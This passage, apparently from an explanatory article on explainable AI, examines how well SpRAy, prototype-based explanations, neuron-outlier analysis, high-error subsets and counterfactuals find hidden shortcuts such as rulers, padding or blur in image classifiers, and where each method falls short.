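| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Unwarned participants who saw attribution maps or concept scores rated the spurious models one point lower than the normal ones. But a one-point difference on a five-point scale is weak evidence. Warned participants who saw no explanation rated the spurious models one point higher, with no obvious reason to prefer them. The rankings of training images made participants equally doubtful about both kinds of model.

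The ratings also don't show whether anyone identified the artefact. Someone could rate a model 3 because the maps looked messy, and someone else could notice the artefact but consider it harmless. The results support the researchers' conclusion that these explanations are unreliable for finding unsuspected shortcuts, but don't measure how often people find one.

SpRAy's defenders can reply that the study tested neither LRP nor clustering. An analyst using SpRAy compares many maps from one model, so unusual images stand out without anyone having to choose them. Some evidence supports this reply. Clustering exposed the aeroplane padding, and Delzer and Bender had not set out to find the black bar in the tissue images.

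The reply doesn't show that clustering works when the shortcut barely shows up in the maps, as may be the case with blur. Clustering could still work, because a cluster needs only a consistent difference between maps, even one in the wrong place. But someone would have to recognise the blur from the cluster, and a person who expects an object may overlook it. Experienced researchers, not a random selection of users, found the padding and the bar.

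In a fairer test, analysts would examine SpRAy clusters from spurious and normal models without knowing which were which. Researchers would then count how many artefacts the analysts named correctly and how often they raised a false alarm.

### Other ways to search

Other methods have different blind spots, so they can be useful after SpRAy has found nothing.

| Search | What it needs | What it can miss |
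|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of concept relevance | Internal relevance for many images, and channels that a person can interpret | A shortcut in only a few images |
| Outlying neurons or directions | Access to an internal layer, and usually a set of reference images | A dominant shortcut, or one that shares neurons with valid features |
| Subsets with high error | Correct class labels, and images on which the shortcut fails | A shortcut that gives the right answer on every available image |
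| Counterfactual explanations | A realistic image generator, and someone to judge the changes | A change that is hard to see or that the generator cannot make |

Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) are the closest method to SpRAy. As Pahde and colleagues describe it, PCX takes the maximum relevance in each channel and fits a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the images as overlapping clouds of points. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, a typical combination of channels for the class. The analyst inspects all the prototypes, including the one for the largest cloud, so PCX can reveal a shortcut that most images share.

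Suppose a channel that responds to rulers has a relevance of 8 when a ruler is present and 0 otherwise. If all 500 images in a class have a ruler, the prototype has a value of 8 for that channel, which the analyst can see. If only five have one and they fall in the same cluster as the rest, the value is 0.08.

The analyst can also compare neurons instead of images. Pahde and colleagues calculated how similarly the channels in their melanoma classifier contributed across the images, and found outlying groups that responded to rulers and to a bluish tint. DORA, a related method that compares neurons by how they respond to one another's preferred images, found rulers and white hair. In principle, a channel that responds only to rulers could stand out even if few images contain rulers, because the comparison is between channels.

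These methods assume that an unwanted feature looks unusual inside the network, which is not always true. Pahde and colleagues report that dominant artefacts, such as a timestamp they had added to images of the digestive tract, may not appear as clear outliers. The brightness change in the chest X-rays was also hard to see in the plot of neurons, although SpRAy and PCX revealed it.

Directions that combine several neurons can represent features that no single neuron does. Algorithms can find such directions without labels, but there may not be one that corresponds to the shortcut among them. Another approach, automatic concept extraction, cuts images into segments and clusters them. Adebayo and colleagues tried several segmentation algorithms, which isolated the hospital tag in only 25 percent of the examples and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

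Searching for subsets with high error is often the simplest option. At the clinic, the ruler classifier misclassified ten diseased leaves without a ruler and ten healthy leaves with one, so an analyst who looked through just those 20 would have a good chance of noticing the pattern. The method Just Train Twice similarly treats examples that a weaker model gets wrong as likely members of underrepresented groups.

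The search should use held-out images, since a network that has memorised its training set makes no errors there. Held-out images may still yield too few errors to show a pattern; the hospital-tint network made only two in validation. Pathak and colleagues' review of detection methods notes that analysing performance by subgroup requires subgroup labels and works best with large samples. Reading through the errors requires no such labels, but is practical only if there are few enough to read. If every diseased leaf has a ruler and no healthy leaf does, a network that relies on the ruler makes no errors, so the search cannot reveal the shortcut.

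Counterfactual explanations may still work in that case. Delzer and Bender cite earlier experiments in which CFKD, the correction method based on generated counterexamples, reduced a model's bias even when the confounder matched the class perfectly. For this to work, the explainer had to change the confounder separately from the real feature. The explainer they used can also produce several counterfactuals for one image, blocking the changes it has already made so that the next one must alter something else. This makes a strong shortcut less likely to hide a weaker one.

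But a person still has to understand the changes. In one version of the tissue dataset, the method failed to improve the classifier even though the generated images looked plausible. Some changes were almost invisible, and the researchers could not work out what had gone wrong.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare all of these searches on the same set of hidden shortcuts. The closest is by Pahde and colleagues, who in 2025 applied SpRAy to input and internal relevance and also looked for outlying neurons, with some further results for PCX. They found each artefact with at least one method, but no method was best for all of them. However, their comparison was mainly visual, and they had added several of the artefacts themselves and knew about others from earlier work. They did not report detection or false-alarm rates, or include high-error subsets or counterfactuals. Delzer and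 Bender tested counterfactuals in 2026 as a way to correct classifiers, so their results don't show whether an analyst would discover more shortcuts with counterfactuals than with SpRAy. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* offers a measure for unknown shortcuts that is meant to be comparable across all types of explanation, which could make a broader comparison easier.
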